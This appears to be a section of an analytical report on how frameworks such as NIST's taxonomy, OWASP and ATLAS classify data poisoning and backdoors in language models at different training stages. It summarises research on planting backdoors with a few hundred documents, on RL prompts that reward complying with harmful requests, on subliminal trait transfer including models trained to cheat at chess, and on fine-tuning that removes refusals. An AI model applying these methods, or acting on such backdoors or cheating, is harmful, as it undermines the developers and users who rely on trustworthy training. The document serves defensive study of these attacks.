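The second edition still uses "fine-tuning" loosely. In one place the term covers everything between pretraining and deployment. In the diagram it means only the step that uses example answers, and elsewhere it means the changes a customer makes to a finished model. These meanings involve different datasets and owners, so a reader can't tell from the word alone whose data an attacker would have to reach. A separate diagram of how companies develop and release a model uses "post-training" for the broad sense, which is clearer.

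### A customer who removes the refusals

When a customer fine-tunes a model to stop it refusing harmful requests, Vassilev and colleagues call this "fine-tuning circumvention". Under NIST's 2025 terms, it is not necessarily data poisoning. They treat access to a public fine-tuning service as control of the model, the same power an attacker has over a model whose weights are free to download. The attacker's goal is misuse, which they define as getting around restrictions the system's owner has imposed.

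Bowen and colleagues called this case data poisoning. NIST's term is better because it distinguishes such a customer from a developer who unknowingly trains on someone else's bad examples.

The boundary is less clear when the customer shares the fine-tuned model. Someone might fine-tune an open model on poisoned examples and then publish it. In NIST's terms, the people who download it would face model poisoning, because the attacker has supplied a malicious model. In *SilentCall*, for example, Pallakonda and colleagues imagined an attacker who trains and publishes an agent.

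### What the identifiers leave out

The executive summary of NIST's taxonomy lists an attack's stage as one of the five criteria for classifying it. But Vassilev and colleagues mostly use "stage" to distinguish training from deployment, which they call a major division. Their index of identifiers doesn't separate pretraining from fine-tuning.

NIST's closest identifier for the two training stages is NISTAML.037, which labels the passage that discusses them. In the index, however, its title is "Training Data Attacks" and it appears only under privacy compromises, so a reader who starts there would probably take it to mean stealing private information from training data. The section on poisoning the data of generative models covers the separate stages in the most detail, but it has no identifier at its head.

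The index also differs from the rest of the document in other places. The text discusses data poisoning as a supply-chain attack, but the index lists only model poisoning under that heading. The main diagram of generative attacks links data poisoning and backdoors to misuse as well as to other goals, but the index lists only prompt injection under misuse. Fine-tuning circumvention appears in the diagram but has no identifier.

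NIST may correct some of these mismatches. Since June 2025, its web page for Vassilev and colleagues' second edition has carried a notice of an error on page x, the first page of the index. The correction may not affect most of the mismatches above, because they involve the generative entries, which are largely on the next page.

An incident record that gives only the identifier therefore omits the training stage. NISTAML.023 would apply both to a backdoor from 250 web documents and to one from 50 fine-tuning examples. The first might require a new base model, while a developer could fix the second by deleting the examples and repeating post-training. It would be sensible to also record the training stage and the source of the data.

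### One poisoned page under the three frameworks

Suppose an attacker edits a web page so that it presents a harmful command as the normal response to a certain phrase. A crawler collects this page and others like it, and a developer pretrains a model on them. The model has a backdoor that the phrase activates. A second company downloads the model and builds an assistant with it.

Several of NIST's 2025 labels could apply, depending on which part of this chain one is describing.

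| Part of the case | NIST label | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets altered pages into the training data | Data poisoning, NISTAML.013 | Well |
| The phrase makes the model issue the command | Backdoor poisoning, NISTAML.023 | Well, though the attacker may not control the inputs |
| The model misbehaves on the attacker's chosen queries | Targeted poisoning, NISTAML.024 | Partly |
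| The second company receives an unsafe model from a supplier | Supply-chain model poisoning, NISTAML.051 | Poorly, because the supplier is honest |

Targeted poisoning and backdoor poisoning are hard to tell apart for language models. Vassilev and colleagues give an example of targeted poisoning in which a model produces bad output when a query contains a trigger word or phrase. Most researchers would call that a backdoor. The difference is clearer for classifiers, where a targeted attack changes the answer for a few specific inputs and a backdoor changes it for any input with the trigger added.

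The last label fits poorly because NIST describes model poisoning as the work of an attacker who offers a malicious model or alters one. Here the developer published a poisoned model in good faith. The result for the second company is much the same as if an attacker had supplied the model, since the company has no access to the pretraining data and has to treat the weights as untrusted. NIST's terms adequately describe what the attacker did, but they have no exact label for a victim two steps away from the poisoned data.

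Under the 2024 edition, the same case would be a poisoning attack through the supply chain. That edition has no codes, so the reader would have to add whether the result was a backdoor.

OWASP called its entry "Training Data Poisoning" in its 2023 list and "Data and Model Poisoning" in its 2025 list. The newer title could cover the whole chain, from the edited page to the model that the second company downloads. The entry explicitly mentions pretraining data, so someone using it would have a reason to note the training stage. The disadvantage of such a broad title is that it would also cover an attacker altering the weights directly, which calls for a different investigation.

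In ATLAS, the edited page falls under poisoned training data. If the attacker had uploaded a finished dataset for developers to download, the technique for publishing poisoned datasets would fit better. Changing the model's weights would fall under the technique for altered models. In this case, the NIST label mainly describes the effect, the OWASP entry highlights the stage, and the ATLAS technique describes the attacker's action.

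The labels diverge further if the attacker puts the same false statement into a fine-tuning dataset and produces the same backdoor. NIST's codes for data poisoning and backdoor poisoning stay the same. OWASP's heading does too, although the kind of data named under it changes. The ATLAS technique might change, but only if the attacker published the dataset instead of contributing to someone else's.

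### What "embedding" can mean

OWASP's 2025 entry covers embedding data as well as pretraining and fine-tuning data, which could make embedding look like a third training stage. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text. Texts with similar meanings usually have similar vectors. The term can refer to three different things, and poisoning each has different consequences.

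Every language model begins processing text by looking up a vector for each token in a table. These vectors are parameters learned during pretraining, and fine-tuning may adjust them. Poisoned data at either stage can alter them, so this doesn't need a separate category of poisoning. An attacker who edited the table directly would be tampering with the model's weights, which NIST calls model poisoning.

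An embedding model turns whole passages into vectors, usually so that a program can search for passages by meaning. It is separate from the language model that writes the answer and has its own training data, which an attacker could poison to make the search return the wrong passages. This is data poisoning in the full sense, but it changes the embedding model's parameters and leaves the language model's unchanged.

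Finally, a company may use retrieval-augmented generation. It runs its documents through an embedding model and stores the resulting vectors in a database. When a user asks a question, a program finds the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds their text to the prompt. If an attacker adds a false document to the database, the assistant may repeat its false claims even though no model was trained on them.

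NIST separates this last case from poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues include a diagram of a financial assistant in which documents from a vector database enter the model's context at runtime. They call an attacker's power over such documents "resource control" and the resulting attack "indirect prompt injection". The latter term more naturally describes a document with hidden instructions for the model than one that merely contains a false figure, although the attacker needs the same access to plant either one.

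The distinction matters most when a company has to repair the damage. If an attacker planted a false document in a database, the company can delete it and, if necessary, create new vectors for the remaining documents, and the assistant will stop finding it. If the attacker poisoned the embedding model, the company would have to replace that model and recompute every stored vector. Neither repair involves retraining the language model, though the term "poisoning" might suggest that it does.

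The web page in the earlier example might cause harm both by entering a pretraining corpus and by turning up when the finished assistant searches the web, so an investigator would need to test the assistant without its search tool.

### The reasons NIST gives

Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, in the past, one organisation usually collected and labelled the data, then trained, checked and deployed the model in a single pipeline. With generative AI, they explained, an application developer often starts from a foundation model that somebody else trained. Pretraining and fine-tuning can therefore take place in different companies, with different data and different people responsible for checking it.

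The 2025 edition keeps this explanation and adds that a weakness in one foundation model can affect many applications. This wider reach is a good reason to consider pretraining separately, even if it is no easier to attack. A poisoned fine-tuning set may damage one company's assistant, while a backdoor in a base model ends up in the models of every company that builds on it, provided it survives their training.

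Another reason is that large models need so much data that developers have to scrape many sources. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate from the Chinchilla research that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens. They note that usually no single organisation controls all of this data, and that some datasets consist of links to other people's servers. A company can't protect those servers as it would its own network. They also mention free tools that let artists poison their images to deter AI companies from using them, and warn that malicious people could use the same tools.

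Attackers may target fine-tuning and human feedback for what these steps do, as well as for the access they offer. Developers use them to reduce harmful output, so attackers who want that output have a motive to interfere. Vassilev and colleagues mention a poisoned trigger that works as a universal jailbreak, which makes the model comply with any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr created such a trigger by poisoning human feedback. Vassilev and colleagues also cite TrojanPuzzle, an attack by Aghakhani and colleagues that makes a code-suggestion model propose insecure code.

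These reasons all concern how developers organise training and where the data comes from. Neither edition supports the division with an experiment that attacks both stages and compares the results. The second edition's claim that poisoning can require "a relatively small portion of the total dataset" is about data poisoning in general. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the dataset.

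Vassilev and colleagues also report that backdoors in pretrained models can persist when users fine-tune the models or apply safety training, but they do not give this as a reason for dividing training data by stage. They are discussing malicious models offered for download, not models pretrained on a few poisoned web pages.

In the same discussion of suppliers, Vassilev and colleagues cite Goldwasser and colleagues, who proposed backdoors that nobody could detect even in principle, but add that these may not prove practical. If they did, a company that downloads a model could not rely on inspecting it and would have to decide how far to trust whoever trained it.

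NIST recommends much the same defences throughout, so defences don't explain the division either. Vassilev and colleagues write that measures against poisoning in generative AI "largely overlap" with those for predictive AI. The main exception is checking hashes of web downloads, which applies mostly to pretraining data. They concede that poison in a large corpus may be very difficult to find, and that methods with proven guarantees are hard to apply to very large models.

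An early defence shows how big that challenge is. Nelson and colleagues developed a method for spam filters that tests each training example and discards any that make the model less accurate. This would take about 2.27 million tests for the Olmo 3 Think fine-tuning set and 3.87 billion for the pretraining corpus. Later versions need less computation, but the method still relies on a fall in accuracy, which a backdoor that stays inactive without its trigger would hardly cause. NIST's list of defences would be more useful if it indicated which ones are feasible at each stage.

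### Incidents outside both stages

The 2025 edition has a new section on real poisoning attacks, which Vassilev and colleagues begin by calling such attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because the attacker needs some control over training. This is hard to reconcile with their statement, a few pages earlier in the chapter on predictive AI, that someone with limited money could control part of the public datasets used for training.

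In one incident from MITRE ATLAS, attackers used a popular virus-sharing platform to submit many similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files. This caused the service to misclassify that family. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious emails would get through.

The other incident involved Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of release because users had taught it to misbehave. Tay is the only one of these systems that generated text, and it was far simpler than a modern assistant.

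In each incident, the attackers supplied bad data after the system's release and relied on the developer to keep updating it with new data. Vassilev and colleagues describe this as a risk of online learning, in which a model continues to train on the data it receives in use. They divide generative training into pretraining and fine-tuning, and online learning has no obvious place in either.

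## Training steps that fit neither stage

Other kinds of training besides online learning are also hard to classify as pretraining or fine-tuning. Many developers now add a separate phase between the two, and some companies resume pretraining on their own files. Models generate much of the data that other models train on, and reinforcement learning has no example answers to poison. In each case, the risk depends on who can reach the data, who checks it, how much of it there is, and how much training follows.

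### Midtraining

Mo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models*, describe midtraining as a set of late phases in which developers improve data quality, adjust the learning rate and extend the length of text the model can handle. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) explains that developers often cut back general web text during midtraining so that specialised data makes up more of the mix.

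For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues drew 100 billion tokens from a pool of about 2 trillion, favouring code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They also deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but some of the text resembles fine-tuning data.

Poison would be less diluted in midtraining than in pretraining. The 250 documents that backdoored every model in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiments contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.000007% of Olmo 3's pretraining corpus but 0.0004% of its midtraining mix, a share about sixty times as large. Less training would also follow the poison. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, about 3.1 trillion tokens of base-model training come after an average pretraining document, compared with about 100 billion after an average midtraining document.

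Poisoning a larger share of the data may not help an attacker much, because the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more. Placing the poison near the end of training could help more, but developers usually lower the learning rate by then, and a lower rate weakened poison placed at the end of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning runs.

Their closest test to midtraining was the Pythia run that received poison near the end of pretraining, when the learning rate was low. The model still acquired the backdoor after about four fully poisoned batches. A low learning rate therefore doesn't rule out an attack, but an outsider could hardly arrange for 4,096 poisoned sequences to arrive together. Unlike in midtraining, the model had trained on ordinary pretraining text rather than a specially selected mix.

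Souly and colleagues point out that poison added late in training may be easier to detect, because less clean training follows to stop the model from responding to strings that only resemble the trigger.

Nobody seems to have published a test that puts poison only in a midtraining mix. Hu and colleagues modelled their agent pipeline on Olmo 3's but left out midtraining, going straight from pretraining to supervised fine-tuning.

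An attacker would probably need a different route into this data than into the web corpus. A comment under a news article is unlikely to get into a selection of code and mathematics, but a public set of worked problems might. The Olmo team assessed individual sources and then tested candidate mixes by the quality of the resulting models. Those tests could catch data that makes a model worse, but a backdoored model usually scores about as well as a clean one.

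Poisoning introduced during midtraining or the long-context stage would take less time to repair than poisoning introduced during pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter model, midtraining took about a day and a half, the long-context stage about a day, and post-training nine days, so a developer could redo everything from midtraining onward in under two weeks.

### Continued pretraining on a company's documents

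A company can take an open model and continue pretraining it on its own manuals, support tickets and reports. As in the original pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents, but in most other respects this step is closer to fine-tuning.

Suppose the company has 100,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and an attacker has planted 250 of them. Someone who reads 1,000 randomly chosen documents has about a 92% chance of finding at least one planted document, assuming they recognise it. At a minute per document, the reading takes about 17 hours. Strangers on the web can't add to these documents directly, but employees, contractors and perhaps customers who write support tickets can. The company may do little training after this step, and if something goes wrong it can start again from the open model.

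Review is probably the weak point, because people wrote these documents for their colleagues and perhaps nobody checked them as training data. The poison that worked best for Hu and colleagues looked like maintenance guides and notes on software changes, which would fit easily among a company's files.

Direct evidence is limited. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media was a form of continued pretraining, but they trained their model on the material in concentrated form, so the experiment doesn't show how 250 documents among 100,000 would affect a model.

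### Subliminal learning

When a model writes training data, an attacker who controls that model or its instructions can influence every example. Reading the examples may not reveal the problem. Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

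The teacher and student have to share a base model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model in Cloud and colleagues' experiments. One hypothesis is that a model's parameters link unrelated tokens, so training the model to favour certain numbers also makes certain animals more probable. Only copies of the same base model would share these accidental links.

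A developer may use one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base. If the first version has a backdoor, the developer might unintentionally pass it to the second, even if no training example contains the trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then had it write number sequences with no names and no French. A student model trained on those sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the female names used to train the teacher, 20.2% of prompts with other female names, and none of the prompts with male names or no name.

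In another experiment, researchers altered a teacher model's internal activity so that it cheated at a computer chess task. Student models trained on number sequences generated by this teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unaltered or randomly altered teachers tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games.

An attacker who publishes a dataset would find this harder to reproduce, because a published dataset normally contains only the tokens the teacher chose. In the chess experiment, and apparently in the French one, the student trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The team also passed on the French backdoor through chosen tokens alone, but used a different kind of teacher and 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000. Ordinary text was enough to pass on a harmless skill. Training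 on 11,000 of a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%.

Nief and colleagues think the effect depends on LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning. LoRA keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and trains two small matrices, A and B, to give

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

where α sets the size of the change and the rank r limits how complex it can be. The preference for cats passed most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. At much higher ranks the effect weakened, and it disappeared when the team trained all the weights.

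The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation, which acted as an accidental trigger. A student trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when tested without a system prompt. The original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers.

Dubiński and colleagues used LoRA for all their students, so their results don't answer this objection. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes them. For now, subliminal learning looks unreliable for an attacker who can't control how the student is trained.

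Such poisoning would still be hard to find by reading the data. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest instead examining the gradients the data produces. In their experiments, these gradients correlated with the changes they had made to the teacher model's internal activity.

### Hidden preferences that cross between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for a shared base model by using ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers. They told a teacher model to be brief and to feel positively about a target, such as the United Kingdom, and then had it answer prompts from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. They discarded answers that matched any of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which another model detected the sentiment. The remaining answers seemed ordinary except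 that they were short.

Student models from other families still acquired the preference. The table shows attack success rates for three students trained on 20,000 answers from Gemma 3. The researchers measured success by asking each model for its favourite of a given kind. Models trained on clean answers scored 0%.

| Student | Target: Ronald Reagan | Target: Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
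| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

None of the 11 defences the team applied to the data consistently stopped the attack. These defences included rewriting every answer with another model and filtering with a model that had exact details of how the attack worked. The team also trained a classifier to tell apart clean answers and four kinds of poisoned ones, but it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

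The preference may pass between families through faint traces in the wording. One filter removed some answers with noticeably British phrasing, and weaker hints could remain in answers that look neutral individually. This is a guess, and the hints would have to survive rewriting.

The attack seems to need a large share of the data. Most tests used entirely poisoned datasets. When Draganov and colleagues added clean answers, 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked about as well as 4,000 with 6,000. Success therefore depended on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the count. This differs from the backdoor results of Souly and colleagues, perhaps because this preference had no trigger and clean answers could compete with it.

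An outsider who adds a few hundred examples to a large dataset would therefore probably fail, but a compromised model that generates most of the dataset would be a more serious threat. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, for example, generated most of the example answers for Olmo 3 Think, a share of the data that few outsiders could supply. Nobody suggests that either model was compromised.

### Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker

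In reinforcement learning, an attacker can poison the task, the environment in which the model attempts it, or the grader. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the tasks. They combined ordinary problems in mathematics, science or programming with harmful requests, and wrote the prompts so that a model that refused the request would also leave the problem unsolved. The unmodified checker graded only the solution, so it rewarded compliance with the harmful request.

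Two hundred poisoned prompts, about 2% of the data, backdoored five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters. With the trigger present, the backdoored models gave harmful answers in 60.5% to 76.3% of tests, compared with 9.0% to 24.6% for the original models. The team report that 200 prompts worked about equally well with different amounts of clean data. Their full training sets had 8,000 to 13,000 problems, so the results don't show whether 200 would be enough among Olmo 3 Think's 104,869 problems.

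Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only if the model sometimes shows it. For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers, and the training algorithm gave each one a weight of

A = (r − mean reward)/(standard deviation of the rewards)

where r is that answer's reward. If all eight answers refuse, the model learns nothing. If one complies and earns a reward of 1 while the others get 0, its weight is about +2.6 and each refusal's is about −0.4. A model that complies 1% of the time has about an 8% chance of producing at least one such answer in a group of eight, and one that complies 10% of the time has about a 57% chance.

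The choice of prompts therefore matters a great deal. Guo and colleagues used other models to find prompts that sometimes produced both a harmful answer and a correct solution. When they skipped this check, success on one benchmark fell from 59.0% to 9.3%. The 200 prompts were carefully selected, and an attacker who chose prompts at random would probably need many more.

The trigger was also a long set of instructions, which is easier to detect than a short string. Even without poisoning, it raised the original model's success rate on the same benchmark from 2% to 18%.

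The researchers also planted backdoors in a 3-billion-parameter model through supervised fine-tuning. On familiar kinds of request, about 50 poisoned examples matched the effect of 200 prompts in reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement-learning backdoor carried over better to other harmful tasks, succeeding 81.9% of the time, compared with 38.9% for a model fine-tuned on 200 examples. It also resisted two specialised defences better. Backdoors were hardest to plant through human feedback, as Rando and Tramèr's earlier results would suggest.

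Altering the grader or the environment would be more direct, because the attacker could then reward the behaviour itself. Guo and colleagues didn't test this, so their results don't show how many tests or reference answers an attacker would need to alter. The model would still have to produce the behaviour before any grader could reward it. The 2025 attack through user ratings in *LLM Hypnosis* got around this limit with prompts that sometimes made the model produce the false statement, which the attacker could then rate highly.

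### Stage names and properties

The table compares these cases by their properties instead of their names. The entries for continued pretraining describe the hypothetical company above. The last column is partly a judgement about what developers are likely to check.

| Training step | Who could supply poison | Amount of data | Training that follows | Likely review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining, Olmo 3 | Publishers of selected web text and datasets | 100 billion tokens | Long-context training and post-training | Tests of model quality |
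| Continued pretraining | Anyone who can add to the company's files | 100 million tokens | Little or none | Perhaps none |
| Model-written answers, Olmo 3 Think | Whoever controls the model that writes them | 2.27 million examples | Preference training and reinforcement learning | Filters and samples |
| Reinforcement learning, Olmo 3 Think | Publishers of problem sets | 104,869 prompts | None | Whether the answers are correct |

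A developer can use a stage name to identify which part of training to repeat, but the name can mislead people about other features of the step. People who class midtraining as pretraining may assume that its data is unselected and that trillions of tokens of training remain, while those who class it as fine-tuning may overlook the web text in it. Graf and colleagues worry about pretraining because nobody can vet a web-scale corpus and repair may mean retraining from scratch. Neither concern applies to a company that continues pretraining on its own documents. Model-written data can appear at any stage, so a stage name doesn't indicate whether it is present.

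Some of these errors depend on how people define fine-tuning. Li and colleagues define it broadly enough to include continued pretraining, which is more helpful than classing that step as pretraining. But their definition also includes reinforcement learning, where a reviewer who looks for bad example answers will find none.

Classifying training steps by access to the data, dataset size, how much training remains and how well the data is reviewed works well for midtraining and continued pretraining, but it misses other differences that matter for poisoning. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning could use the same 10,000 public problems and each come last in training, yet Guo and colleagues found that they needed different amounts of poison and produced backdoors that generalised differently. A small, thoroughly checked set of number sequences would look safe on all four properties,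 but it might still pass a trait from the model that generated it to a student model with the same base model.

Recording what the training rewards and which model wrote the data would help with both of those cases, but it wouldn't distinguish the two kinds of poisoned document that Hu and colleagues tested. Documents that stated rules worked far better than documents that gave demonstrations, although the access, poison rate and later training were the same.
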